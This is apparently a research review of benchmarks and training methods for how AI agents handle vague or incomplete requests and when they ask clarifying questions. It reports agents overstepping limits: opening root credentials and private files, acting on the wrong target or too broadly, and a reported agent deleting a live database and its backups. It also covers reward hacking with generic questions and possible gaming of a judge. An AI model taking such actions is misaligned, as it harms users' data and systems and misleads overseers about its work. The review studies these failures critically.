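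The benchmark scores agents on rules they were never told, and in this example the request even encourages them to break one. The score of zero is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents would cause harm if a user forgot to state a rule. A cleaner test would delete the prohibition from the request and leave the warnings in the tool descriptions, but Huang and colleagues did not include such a test.

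The hidden rules still measure something users care about, which is whether the agent did what they would have allowed. In a task that involved creating a storage bucket, GLM-5.3 in Codex read an account profile and a packet of root credentials in all three runs with missing constraints. Most users would object to that even if they hadn't thought to forbid it.

The ambiguous version is a somewhat fairer test. In the meeting task, the agent still has instructions not to retrieve clearly secret material, but the tool description now presents the validation packet as part of completing the submission. Across all tasks, agents broke a rule in more than half of the runs with ambiguous constraints.

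The final result may show no sign of a violation. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the same access-log report in 12 runs, six with complete requests and six with ambiguous constraints, although it broke an access rule in five of those runs. A training reward based only on the report would have given all 12 runs the same credit. For constraints like this, a builder would also need to record and score the agent's actions.

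### What answers might have changed

Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so an agent that stopped to ask usually failed the task. Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have been worth by comparing each run that contained a question with fully specified runs of the same task by the same pairing:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 otherwise, and F is the share of the same pairing's three attempts at the complete task that succeeded. For example, if an agent asks a question and fails, and F is 2/3, the run counts as 2/3 of a success.

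| Condition | Runs with a question | Observed success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The estimated gain is largest for missing goals, mainly because agents asked questions in nearly a third of those runs. It is small for missing constraints because agents asked in only 4.9% of runs. The complete runs matching that 4.9% succeeded 64.8% of the time, so the estimated gain is 0.049 × 0.648 ≈ 0.032, or 3.2%.

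These estimates are probably optimistic about the runs they change. They assume that any question gets the agent all the missing information, even if it asked about something else. They also leave out any violation committed before the question. An agent that opened the credentials and then asked about the deadline would be treated as if it had received the full request from the start.

The harness affected how often agents asked. Averaged over the five models and the six unclear conditions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw but only 3.0% in OpenClaw. A developer who trains a model to ask in one harness should check whether it also asks in others.

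Success on fully specified tasks was also a poor predictor of success on unclear ones. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates on fully specified tasks but the lowest average success rates on unclear ones, at 17.0% for Sol and 13.6% for Luna. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest average on unclear tasks, at 24.8%.

### When a simulated user answers

LHAW can measure the effect of answers directly, because a simulated user supplies the deleted details on request. Pu and colleagues tested agents with and without a tool for asking the user, and told those with the tool that the task might be missing critical information. The models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, date from around the turn of 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them.

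The table shows pass@3, the percentage of unclear tasks that each agent completed at least once in three attempts. Each cell gives the score without the tool, then the score with it.

| Benchmark and model | Goal | Constraint | Input | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 → 73 | 37 → 78 | 41 → 84 | 92 → 92 |
| MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Pro | 46 → 73 | 31 → 71 | 49 → 90 | 83 → 83 |
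| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 48 → 71 | 33 → 78 | 35 → 76 | 75 → 83 |
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35 → 67 | 35 → 71 | 35 → 65 | 75 → 92 |
| MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Flash | 42 → 65 | 33 → 61 | 39 → 65 | 92 → 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 61 → 87 | 66 → 92 | 78 → 96 | 83 → 100 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64 → 71 | 82 → 76 | 91 → 87 | 92 → 92 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 60 → 60 | 82 → 74 | 87 → 87 | 67 → 83 |
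| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 57 → 67 | 70 → 64 | 78 → 96 | 83 → 92 |

Without the tool, missing constraints were the hardest category for four of the five models on MCP-Atlas, while Sonnet did about equally badly on missing goals, constraints and inputs. On SWE-Bench Pro, missing goals were hardest for all four models. One possible reason is that an agent can often work out from a code repository which file to change and which conventions to follow, but not what the user wants fixed.

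Judging by the percentages, each benchmark has only 12 context gaps, so there is limited evidence that they are as easy to handle as they look. One extra success raises the score by 8.3 percentage points, so the differences between models in this column mean very little.

The comparison also depends on how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. They selected them partly by how often agents failed in trial runs, and on half of the MCP-Atlas tasks, agents had always failed without the deleted details. If fewer context gaps came from that half, agents would score higher on context gaps for that reason alone. In addition, a task that had lost both a goal and a constraint counts in both columns.

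Some changes in the table can't come from answers to a model's questions. When Gemini 3 Flash had the tool on SWE-Bench Pro, it asked no questions, yet its score fell by 8 points on constraints and rose by 17 on context. Chance or the extra instructions must explain those changes, and may also explain similar changes for other models on this benchmark. The gains on MCP-Atlas are larger and more consistent, although Pu and colleagues report two different overall gains for Gemini 3 Pro there, 26 and 31 points.

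On MCP-Atlas, asking questions helped at least as much with missing constraints as with missing goals, but AM-Bench's estimates show almost no gain for constraints. LHAW instructed agents to look for missing details, and they asked questions in 50% to 97% of MCP-Atlas runs, depending on the model. The kinds of constraint also differ. In LHAW, a constraint is often a date range or a rounding rule, which affects the correct answer, whereas in AM-Bench it is usually a limit on what the agent may access, and an agent can produce the correct answer without knowing it.

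Most models did not return to their original scores even when a user was available to answer questions. A language model reviewed the conversations and judged that agents had asked too little in 26% of all runs where they asked questions, and in 48% of such runs that failed. This suggests that one question is often not enough, although the judge was told which details were missing and may have been stricter than a real user.

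### Is a vague detail worse than a missing one?

Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with vague wording lowered agents' success more than deleting it. On TheAgentCompany's office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash had a pass@3 of 19.2% when the detail was vague, 27.5% when a generic phrase replaced it, and 29.6% when it was deleted. AM-Bench seems to show the opposite, since success was lower when information was missing than when it was ambiguous, for goals, context and constraints.

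What each edit leaves behind explains much of the conflict:

| Edited detail | Vague or ambiguous version | Deleted or missing version | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header colour (LHAW) | "A specific shade of blue" | An instruction to change the colour | Unchanged |
| Goal of the file task (AM-Bench) | A request for a suitable summary of the file | Only the file's location | The same file tools in principle, with any hints about the goal removed |
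| Context of the sales report (AM-Bench) | The submission tool and the names of the output files | Neither | The data tool no longer identifies its source as authoritative in either version |
| Constraints on the meeting task (AM-Bench) | A ban on clearly secret material | No ban, and an invitation to use whatever seems useful | Private material looks relevant in both versions |

In LHAW, the vague edit and the deletion both remove the value the agent needs. The agent can't infer sky blue from either "a specific shade of blue" or a blank, so comparing the two edits mainly tests the effect of the remaining words. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague reference makes agents confident in a wrong assumption, while a deletion may help them notice the gap. In AM-Bench, the missing version usually contains less information than the ambiguous one, so the lower scores on the missing version may simply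 reflect how much the researchers removed.

The scoring also affects which gaps look worst, because an agent that noticed a missing goal in AM-Bench and stopped to ask got no reply and no credit. Agents asked in 31.8% of runs with missing goals and 13.2% of runs with ambiguous ones. Once Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers, the success rate was higher for missing goals (36.6%) than for ambiguous ones (31.6%). This fits Pu and colleagues' explanation that a deletion is easier to notice. The results for constraints don't fit that explanation, because agents rarely asked about constraints, whether missing or ambiguous.

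The evidence from LHAW is also limited because it comes from one model and from edits to only 13 original tasks. At least one attempt succeeded on 69 of the 233 versions with deletions and 44 of the 229 with vague wording, but many of these versions share an original task, so they are not independent tests.

Neither benchmark therefore settles whether ambiguity or missing information is worse in general. A better experiment would use two versions of the same task, one with a detail deleted and one with that detail replaced by a phrase that has two readings. Both versions would have the same tools and a user who can answer the agent's questions. Until someone runs it, builders have no good reason to train only on deletions, because vague replacements are useful for training on instructions that an agent can mistake for complete ones.

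### Acting on the wrong target

In software operations, the gaps that matter most are often about which system an agent should change. In 2026, an agent at the company PocketOS that was supposed to work in a test environment reportedly deleted the live database and its backups. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced UnderSpecBench to study this kind of mistake, with 69 tasks such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service.

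They wrote 32 versions of each task, for a total of 2,208 requests, by varying three things:

- The intent has four levels of clarity. The less clear versions give less context and hint that the agent is working on a live system, so it has to judge whether the user wants the action now.
- The target also has four levels. The clearest version names one object, while vaguer ones use phrases such as "the old one" that fit several.
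- The blast radius, or how far the damage from a mistake would spread, is either small or large.

The agents could act without asking for approval. A program compared the system's state before and after each run, so the results don't depend on a language model's judgement. An action was a safe success if the agent changed the right object and nothing else. It exceeded its scope if it affected more than the task required, for example because the agent used an overly broad command.

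These results cover the runs in which an agent acted. Each row compares the clearest requests with the least clear, or a small blast radius with a large one.

| What varied | Safe success | Wrong target | Exceeded scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intent | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Blast radius | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

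Agents did far more harm when the target was unclear than when the intent was unclear. An unclear target is another case of referential ambiguity, but a deleted database, unlike a misplaced Minecraft block, may be impossible to restore. Yet agents acted almost as often when the blast radius was large (64.0% of runs) as when it was small (65.5%).

Agents chose the wrong target or exceeded their scope in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the model and harness. Agents often did nothing, so these mistakes occurred in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. Many of the requests were deliberately vague, so neither range estimates how often such mistakes happen in practice.

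Agents asked for clarification more often as the target became less clear, but unclear intent had a less regular effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness asked in 30.2% of runs at the clearest level of intent, 63.1% at the third level and 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues argue that an agent with several possible targets can list them and ask which one the user means, whereas an agent given vague intent has nothing specific to ask about. But their intent levels also add hints about a live system, and the wording of those hints may have affected how often agents asked.

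AM-Bench's agents asked most often about missing goals. This is compatible with the explanation above, because a missing goal in AM-Bench can leave the agent with nothing to do, while a request with vague intent in UnderSpecBench still suggests an action. The difference fits the earlier finding that models tend to ask when they can't proceed and otherwise rely on a default.

The models also differed widely. DeepSeek-V4 asked in only 1.7% of its runs. It had the highest rate of safe success over all runs (36.8%) but also the highest rate of wrong targets (31.8%), because it acted so often. The harness also affected how often a model asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues recommend rewarding models for asking when the target or scope is unclear and for acting when it is clear, with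 more caution before irreversible actions. They did not train a model to test this.

### Four kinds of faulty request

The most damaging fault also depends on what the agent is working with. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced four kinds of fault into 200 operating-system and database tasks and 150 tasks that use online services. It tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, first without the option to ask questions and then with a simulated user they could ask.

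| Fault | What is wrong with the request | Loss on system and database tasks | Loss on online services | Gain from asking on system and database tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | It doesn't convey the user's real goal | 44.3% | 18.1% | 9.3 points |
| Premise | It assumes something false or impossible | 40.8% | 33.8% | 9.7 points |
| Parameter | A value is missing, altered or hidden among irrelevant details | 49.9% | 20.0% | 19.1 points |
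| Expression | The wording is ambiguous or vague | 45.5% | 12.6% | 15.0 points |

The losses are relative to each model's score on the original requests and are averaged over the seven models. For example, parameter faults reduced GPT-5.2's score on system and database tasks from 91.0% to 46.3%, a loss of 1 − 46.3/91.0 = 49%. The gains are in percentage points and leave out GPT-5.2, because the paper gives two different sets of scores for it.

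Parameter faults were the most harmful on system and database tasks, but the four losses were fairly close, and individual models' scores often varied by several points between trials. False premises were more clearly the most harmful on online services. A false premise is an error rather than a gap, but the agent may still need to consult the user.

Asking helped most with parameter faults, probably because a user can supply a value in a few words. But some of these faults replace the correct value instead of removing it, and an agent then has no reason to ask unless the new value conflicts with something it can check. These results therefore don't separate how well agents handle missing values from how well they handle wrong ones.

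On online services, giving agents the option to ask sometimes lowered their scores sharply. On requests with intention faults, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 51.0% to 1.8% and Llama 4's from 55.7% to 7.3%. Bao and colleagues found that agents often stopped writing tool calls in the required format or gave up too early. Qwen3 also lost at least 20 points on every kind of fault, while the other four models never lost more than about 11. Since the three models' scores fell for all four faults, the cause was probably the added conversation rather than any one category. Before concluding that a model can't handle a category, it would make sense for a builder to check that the model can still use its tools after asking a question.

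Bao and colleagues also recorded whether agents avoided high-risk tools until they had asked a useful question or declined the task. On system and database tasks, agents avoided these tools until then in nearly 60% of cases with intention faults but only about 29% of those with premise or parameter faults.

In one case, a DeepSeek V3 agent could not ask the user for clarification. The user told it to fill in a database column with a "sensible" value where rows were "adequately related". The agent noted that the instruction was ambiguous, then treated rows as related if they listed the same number of games played, and changed the database. It could have left the data alone. A training episode based on this case should give no credit for merely mentioning the ambiguity, since the agent did that and still made the change.

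## Does asking learned on one category carry over to others?

Suppose a builder trains a model on restaurant booking requests that omit the date, party size or budget, then tests it on a request to book for "the team" from someone who belongs to two teams. Under the general-habit hypothesis, the model learns to check for missing information before it acts, so it would also ask which team is coming. Under the separate-skills hypothesis, it learns to ask about each category individually, so it would ask how many people are coming but not which team, and could book for the wrong one. The result could also be a mixture, where the model detects that something is missing but asks about the wrong thing.

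The hypotheses make different predictions about a category that the builder leaves out of training. One way to compare them is to calculate how much of the benefit of training on a category a model gets from training on something else:

transfer share = (score after other training − untrained score) ÷ (score after training on the category − untrained score)

The transfer share should be near 1 if the model learned a general habit of asking, and near 0 if it learned a separate skill for each category. The test also needs to include clear requests, because a model that asks about everything would get a high transfer share without having learned to check whether a request is ambiguous.

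The most direct experiment would be to train a model on every category but one and test it on the one left out. No published study appears to have done this for clarifying questions. The closest is AskBench (February 2026), which trained one model on queries with missing information and another on queries with false premises, then tested each model on both kinds.

### How AskBench works

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) turned ordinary test questions with known answers into dialogues, some with missing information and others with false premises. Each kind had 400 queries, made from 100 questions each from Math500 (competition maths), MedQA (medical exams), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and BBH (varied reasoning problems).

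A language model creates a query with missing information by removing or blurring details that determine the answer, and its list of changes becomes the checklist. For example, one original query asks for an ECG-based diagnosis of a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain. The degraded query is "A patient presents with chest pain. Based on the ECG, what is the diagnosis?" Its checklist includes the patient's age, the medical history, the sudden onset and the ECG details.

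To make a query with a false premise, the language model keeps all the original facts and adds confident but wrong claims. In one example, the user says that the diabetes drug metformin works by stimulating insulin secretion, which it doesn't. The checklist contains the false claims, and the tested model has to correct each one before it answers. Nothing is missing from these queries, so going from queries with missing information to these is a harder test of transfer than going from missing dates to missing budgets.

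In a sample of 50 degraded queries, 25% of the missing details concerned units or quantities, 23% constraints, 18% periods of time, 16% medical or other background, and 11% particular people or things. To find out whether asking carries over between these types, a study would have to train without one type and then test on it, but Zhao and colleagues trained on all of them together and did not report results by type.

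### The rewards for each turn

The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B and trained both models with GRPO on maths and medical questions from other collections. A larger language model simulated the user and judged each turn.

| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Gives an answer | −2.0 |
| Before the last | Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of the checklist | 0.8 |
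| Before the last | Asks about the whole checklist | 1.0 |
| Last | Gives the correct answer | 1.0 |
| Last | Gives a wrong answer | −1.0 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2.0 |

In the chest pain example, an immediate diagnosis receives a penalty of 2.0, even if it is right. "Can you tell me more?" receives a penalty of 0.8 because it names nothing on the checklist. A question about the patient's age and medical history receives a reward of 0.8, as would a question about age alone. The reward for false premises is similar, but an item counts only when the model identifies and corrects the false claim.

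The formula makes no exception for queries that are already complete, and the training batches contained only altered queries. Training therefore gave the models no practice in recognising when to answer immediately. As written, the formula also doesn't exclude details the user has already given, so it may reward a model for asking about them again.

### What carried over

In the normal test, the model had up to three turns and had to answer by the last one. In a stricter version, it had two turns, and its first message could contain only a clarifying question. Accuracy is the share of final answers that were correct. Coverage is the share of answered queries for which the model had resolved the whole checklist before answering.

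| Test | Measure | Untrained | Trained on this problem | Trained on the other problem | Transfer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information, normal | Accuracy | 0.332 | 0.615 | 0.617 | 1.01 |
| Missing information, normal | Coverage | 0.214 | 0.679 | 0.807 | 1.28 |
| False premises, normal | Accuracy | 0.443 | 0.548 | 0.628 | 1.76 |
| False premises, normal | Coverage | 0.188 | 0.894 | 0.641 | 0.64 |
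| Missing information, strict | Accuracy | 0.018 | 0.271 | 0.197 | 0.70 |
| Missing information, strict | Coverage | 0.129 | 0.501 | 0.424 | 0.79 |
| False premises, strict | Accuracy | 0.005 | 0.260 | 0.198 | 0.75 |
| False premises, strict | Coverage | 0.196 | 0.778 | 0.507 | 0.53 |

In the normal test, training on false premises improved accuracy on missing information about as much as training on missing information did. The two scores, 0.615 and 0.617, differ by less than one query in 400. The model trained on missing information also scored higher on false premises than the model trained on them. These accuracy scores look like strong evidence that the models learned a general habit of asking.

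In the strict test, each model did best on the problem it had trained on, by about 30 queries out of 400 for missing information and 25 for false premises. About 70% to 75% of the gain in accuracy still carried over. One explanation is that a model with two chances to ask can recover from a poor first question, while a model with one chance needs to know what to look for.

However, part of the gain in the strict test comes from following its format. Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved all the false claims in 73.5% of the strict false-premise dialogues, but it answered in its first message in 387 of 400 and scored only 1%. Both trained models had learned to wait before answering, which alone would improve their scores on either problem. The results therefore fit a mixture of the two hypotheses, in which waiting before answering carries over fully and knowing what to ask carries over partly.

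Prompting alone produced more than half as much improvement as training. When Zhao and colleagues told the untrained model to ask for missing information as an expert would, its accuracy on missing information rose from 0.332 to 0.491. This fits Su and Cardie's finding that models recognise ambiguity much more often than they ask about it. If a model can already find many gaps but rarely looks for them, training on almost any category could help with the others.

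The researchers also adapted the maths problems from QuestBench, in which one value is missing. The kind of training mattered more on these problems. In the normal test, accuracy rose from 0.320 to 0.539 after training on missing information, but only to 0.388 after training on false premises. The gap was smaller in the strict test, where accuracy was 0.466 after training on missing information and 0.418 after training on false premises.

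### The cost in unnecessary questions

Both models asked more redundant questions after training. The model trained on false premises asked at least one question after resolving the whole checklist in 46.3% of false-premise dialogues and 14.1% of missing-information dialogues. The model trained on missing information did so in 21.0% and 3.0%, respectively. The untrained model did so in less than 1% of each.

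The trained models also asked about requests that were already clear. On IN3, the set of vague and clear tasks for agents, the untrained model answered every clear task directly. The share answered directly fell to 0.625 after training on missing information and to 0.500 after training on false premises. Every rate that Zhao and colleagues report for clear tasks is a multiple of one eighth, which suggests that there were only eight such tasks. If so, the trained models answered five and four of them directly, and the size of the drop is very uncertain.

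Zhao and colleagues treat these extra questions as a secondary matter of efficiency, but they matter more when judging transfer. A model that had learned to always ask first would ask about every category, including those it had not trained on, and its scores would resemble those of a model that had learned to ask only when a request is unclear. To tell the two apart, the test would need many more clear requests, matched to the unclear ones.

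### Unexplained gains on ordinary questions

The researchers also tested the models on the original, complete questions, which require no clarification. Some scores rose so much that they cast doubt on the rest:

| Question set | Untrained | Trained on missing information | Trained on false premises | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 0.760 | 0.780 | 0.720 | 0.952 |
| MedQA | 0.653 | 0.936 | 0.992 | 0.943 |
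| GPQA-Diamond | 0.309 | 0.497 | 0.781 | 0.864 |
| BBH | 0.506 | 0.758 | 0.760 | 0.946 |

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on false premises answered 99.2% of the MedQA medical exam questions correctly, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Learning to ask questions should not give a small model that much medical knowledge, and the paper doesn't explain the increase. The training questions may have overlapped with the test questions. The models may also have learned to write answers that the judge tended to accept, because the same language model gave the rewards and graded the tests. A different judge confirmed that the model trained on missing information did better than the untrained one on degraded queries, but the researchers don't report such a check for MedQA.

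If the models got better at producing answers that the judge marked correct, their accuracy would rise on both missing information and false premises, whatever they had learned about asking. The results for false premises suggest that this happened:

| Queries with false premises | Measure | Untrained | Trained on false premises | Trained on missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Accuracy | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.701 |
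| Maths | Coverage | 0.358 | 0.906 | 0.599 |
| Medicine | Accuracy | 0.357 | 0.566 | 0.739 |
| Medicine | Coverage | 0.094 | 0.969 | 0.812 |

In maths, scores on complete questions barely changed, and neither did accuracy on false premises. Most of the apparent transfer in accuracy comes from subjects where the models also became much better at complete questions. Coverage in maths is probably a better measure of transfer, and it gives a transfer share of (0.599 − 0.358) ÷ (0.906 − 0.358) = 0.44. This supports some transfer, but less than the overall accuracy scores suggest.

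### One question for every category

A model can also seem to have a general habit of asking because one question works for every category. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) shows how a reward can lead to this. The model in that paper kept asking whether the user had anything to add.

The reward measures how much a question and its answer help a language model predict the user's hidden goal:

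R = (1/L) × [log P(goal | history, question, answer) − log P(goal | history)]

L is the length of the goal in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. In one episode, a customer wants to exchange a pair of trainers and pay with a gift card. When the model asked the customer to confirm the exchange, the average log-probability of the goal fell from −3.26 to −3.32, so the reward was about −0.05. When it asked for the payment method, the customer named the gift card. The average rose to −2.62, and the reward was about 0.65.

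The formula scores what the answer reveals, no matter how general the question is. With the cooperative simulator, "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" could recover a shoe size, an address or a payment method, so the model did not need to learn any category. In a leave-one-out test with the same simulator, a model that asked this question would do as well on the category left out of training as on the others, which would look like perfect transfer.

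In training, the researchers used their stricter simulator, which answers general questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", but they returned to the cooperative one for testing. Anyone studying transfer between categories should use a strict simulator for both, or a model could still succeed by asking general questions.

After training on online shopping tasks, the model helped agents with airline tasks it had not seen. Average success across five agents rose from 24.5% without clarification to 29.9% with it. For the Qwen3-8B agent, success rose from 14.3% to 17.3%, a gain of one or two of the 50 tasks. This is transfer to a new domain, but the researchers did not check whether the categories of missing information were also new. When the reward was instead a language model's rating of question quality, the trained model did equally well on shopping tasks with the Qwen3-8B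 agent, but success on airline tasks fell to 8.0%.

*InfoPO* (2026) calls the problem "open-question reward hacking." To test for it, the paper sorts a trained model's questions into targeted ones, which ask for a particular field such as an order number, and generic ones, such as "Could you tell me more?" It then compares how much information each group yields when the user's replies are equally long, since a long reply can change a model's predictions just by containing more text. A builder could run the same comparison for each category.

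AskBench mostly avoids this shortcut, because a generic question earns −0.8 and the simulated user answers only what the model asks. But its reward doesn't penalize asking about too much at once, so a message that requests every detail the model can think of would earn the full 1.0 if it covered the whole checklist. Such a message would also work for many categories. Zhao and colleagues do not report how long the models' questions became.

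People notice general questions even when a simulator accepts them. Sun and colleagues tested their agent, which had been trained on vague requests, with 33 programmers. The agent asked a question in 98% of sessions, and participants considered the number of questions about right in 79%. In written comments, they praised its willingness to clarify but criticised questions that were too general or too numerous. They also said that it sometimes got stuck when the user could not supply a detail.

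### New users and new datasets

Sun and colleagues also tested whether their agent could adapt to kinds of users it had not met in training. They defined 20 preferences about how an agent should ask questions, used 12 in training and held out eight. The training preferences included short questions, multiple-choice questions, and questions only at the beginning. Under the held-out preferences, the agent had to:

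- write its question in Italian
- use at least five languages
- write only in capital letters
- avoid commas
- put the question in JSON, a structured data format
- include a joke
- quote at least three lines of code or text, with their source
- write exactly three sentences

The agent's average score on these eight preferences improved during training. However, all eight concern the form of a question, so a model could follow them all and still ask about the wrong detail. The result is evidence that following style instructions carries over, but it does not show whether an agent trained to ask about missing error messages would also ask about an unclear reference.

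When a comparison model in the same study was trained without the reward for following preferences, its score on the JSON preference fell from about 1.00 to about 0.30. Training can therefore weaken a behaviour that the reward doesn't cover. If the same thing happened with categories, the transfer share for a held-out category would be negative, which neither hypothesis predicts.

Li and colleagues tested their training method, CIGAsk, on several datasets, but only two of them measure whether a trained model's behaviour carries over. CIGAsk combines the bonus for asking at the right time with a reward for useful questions, which depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. The main model was trained on questions about financial tables. The researchers trained the model again for two other datasets, one of questions about passages and one of search questions.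 Those results show that the method works on different data, but they don't show whether a model trained on tables can ask good questions about passages.

When the model could either ask or answer, it asked for clarification on 5.6% of 500 questions from TriviaQA and 9.4% of 500 from NQ Open, the two datasets it had not seen. When it had to answer directly, it scored about the same as the original model, so the training had not damaged its ability to answer.

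Li and colleagues see the low rates as a sign that the model asks selectively. But neither dataset labels which questions are ambiguous, so the model may have missed many ambiguous ones. AmbigNQ, one of the retraining datasets, comes from the same source as NQ Open, and the researchers list 79% of its questions as ambiguous.

The examples don't settle the matter either. In response to "who won oscar for best director this month", the model sensibly asked which year the user meant, but it may have learned to do so in training, since questions about financial tables often omit the period. In another example, it asked which episode of a television series the user meant, a detail that a financial table would not contain. In the third, it just repeated the user's question about a gangster in the form "Do you mean …?" Li and colleagues selected all three examples, and their selection is too small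 to show how often the model asked about unfamiliar kinds of missing information.

*Clarify or Answer* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about images. A model trained to decide whether an image question needed clarification also improved on a dataset it had not seen, which the researchers take as evidence that it learned general patterns. The second dataset included clear questions, so a model could not have succeeded by always asking. But the test did not hold out any category of ambiguity, so the two datasets may share the same categories.

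### Separate directions inside the model

The hypotheses also predict different patterns in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a text. Lexical and scope ambiguity should change these activations similarly if the model has a single general representation of unclear requests, and differently if it represents each category separately.

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, calculated these changes for pragmatic, lexical, scope and syntactic ambiguity. They used sentences from AmbiEnt, each paired with a rewrite that allows only one reading. For each category, they subtracted the activations for the clear sentence from those for the ambiguous one and averaged the results:

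v = (1/N) × Σ [h(ambiguous sentence) − h(clear sentence)]

N is the number of pairs and h is the list of activations at one layer of the model. The result, v, is called a direction. Adding v to the activations should make the model more likely to judge a sentence ambiguous, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect. The directions had both effects, but only weakly.

The researchers calculated a separate direction for each of the four categories because the categories might differ inside the model. They don't report how similar the directions are, so the study doesn't show that models represent the categories differently. Measuring the angles between the directions would be a first step. A better test would be whether the direction for lexical ambiguity can distinguish ambiguous from clear sentences in the scope category.

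An example from Nikas and colleagues hints at some overlap between categories. The unmodified model treated a question about when the current Dalai Lama was born as clear. After the researchers added the direction for syntactic ambiguity, the model responded that several people have held the title, which is a doubt about reference, not syntax. It also invented a successor to support this. A single example can't establish that the model has a general sense of ambiguity, and the researchers describe any conclusions about how models represent ambiguity as preliminary.

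They mainly wanted to know whether the directions could make a model's confidence match its accuracy. Fine-tuning that favoured changes along the four directions reduced the calibration error of Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA from 0.543 to 0.090, while the same method with random directions reduced it to 0.136. This suggests the directions contain useful information, but the method used all four together, and the researchers did not test whether the models asked more questions.

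*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three reasons for not answering: an ambiguous query, a lack of knowledge, and a harmful request. It found that the corresponding directions were partly shared, which fits a mixture of general and specific mechanisms. However, it did not compare one category of ambiguity with another, and a direction that makes a model decline to answer might not make it ask a useful question.

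Even a general signal may depend on where in a conversation the gap appears. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect questions that could not be answered as they stood. Probes trained on single questions did not work on dialogue turns without further training, at least at the layers where they had been most accurate. A builder who trains a model only on opening requests should check whether it also notices gaps that appear later, such as when a user changes a booking to "the other Friday".

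## Should training cover the categories equally?

No published experiment appears to show which category mix best teaches a model to ask, so a builder has to rely on arguments and indirect evidence. There are three main options:

- A balanced mix has the same number of episodes for every category.
- A frequency-matched mix follows how often each gap occurs in real requests.
- A harm-weighted mix has more episodes for the gaps that do more damage to the result.

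The choice of weighting can greatly change the training set. Suppose that, of 100 restaurant requests with one missing detail each, 60 lack a time, 38 lack a budget and two fail to mention a nut allergy. Out of 3,000 episodes, a balanced mix has 1,000 about allergies and a frequency-matched mix has 60. If the builder considers a missed allergy ten times as harmful as either other gap, weighting by harm alone gives 2,500 allergy episodes, and weighting by harm multiplied by frequency gives about 510.

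### The case for each mix

A balanced mix prevents common categories from crowding out rare ones. Crowding out may have occurred when Wang and colleagues used their financial questions for training, since 157 of the 173 concern entity scope or metric definition. After they trained Qwen3-4B on examples of good clarifying questions, it asked about the right category for 69% of 51 held-out questions, up from 25%, but the gains were concentrated in the large categories. The rare categories may also be harder, and the researchers did not train on a balanced set for comparison.

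Equal shares have a clearer advantage in testing, because they make the scores for different categories about equally precise. Luo and colleagues wrote 85 queries for each subtype, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. With nine questions, as in Wang and colleagues' recognition category, the margin is about 33 points. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026) tests coding assistants that adapt to a user over several sessions. It also covers its six kinds of ambiguity equally, with 200 sessions each, but every session combines two kinds, so the scores don't isolate the effect of either one.

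Whether a training set is balanced also depends on the taxonomy. If a builder splits "constraint" into budgets, deadlines and forbidden actions, a balanced set gives constraints three shares instead of one. Equal shares don't guarantee equal results. After Wu and colleagues trained on a balanced set of programming problems, the rates of asking for clarification still differed by 27 points between categories.

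A training mix that matches how often each category occurs in real requests prepares the model for the requests it will receive. It should also help the model learn which gaps are likely, and so when a question is worth asking. To estimate these frequencies, a builder can study how people rewrite their requests. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* used two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent. It derived its categories of scope, terminology and preferences by comparing the first and last versions of queries that the users had rewritten after seeing an answer.

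This method finds only the gaps that users notice. If an agent opens private files while preparing a correct report, the user may never add the missing prohibition. Category frequencies also differ between groups of users. Tang, Soulier and Guigue found that their model labelled far more StackExchange posts than web searches as too narrow, so a training mix that suits one service may not suit another.

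The argument for weighting categories by harm is that users care about the result, and some kinds of missing information affect it much more than others. But the weights depend on what counts as harm. In Huang and colleagues' AM-Bench, missing constraints would get almost no weight if harm meant only an unfinished task, but the most weight if it also included broken rules.
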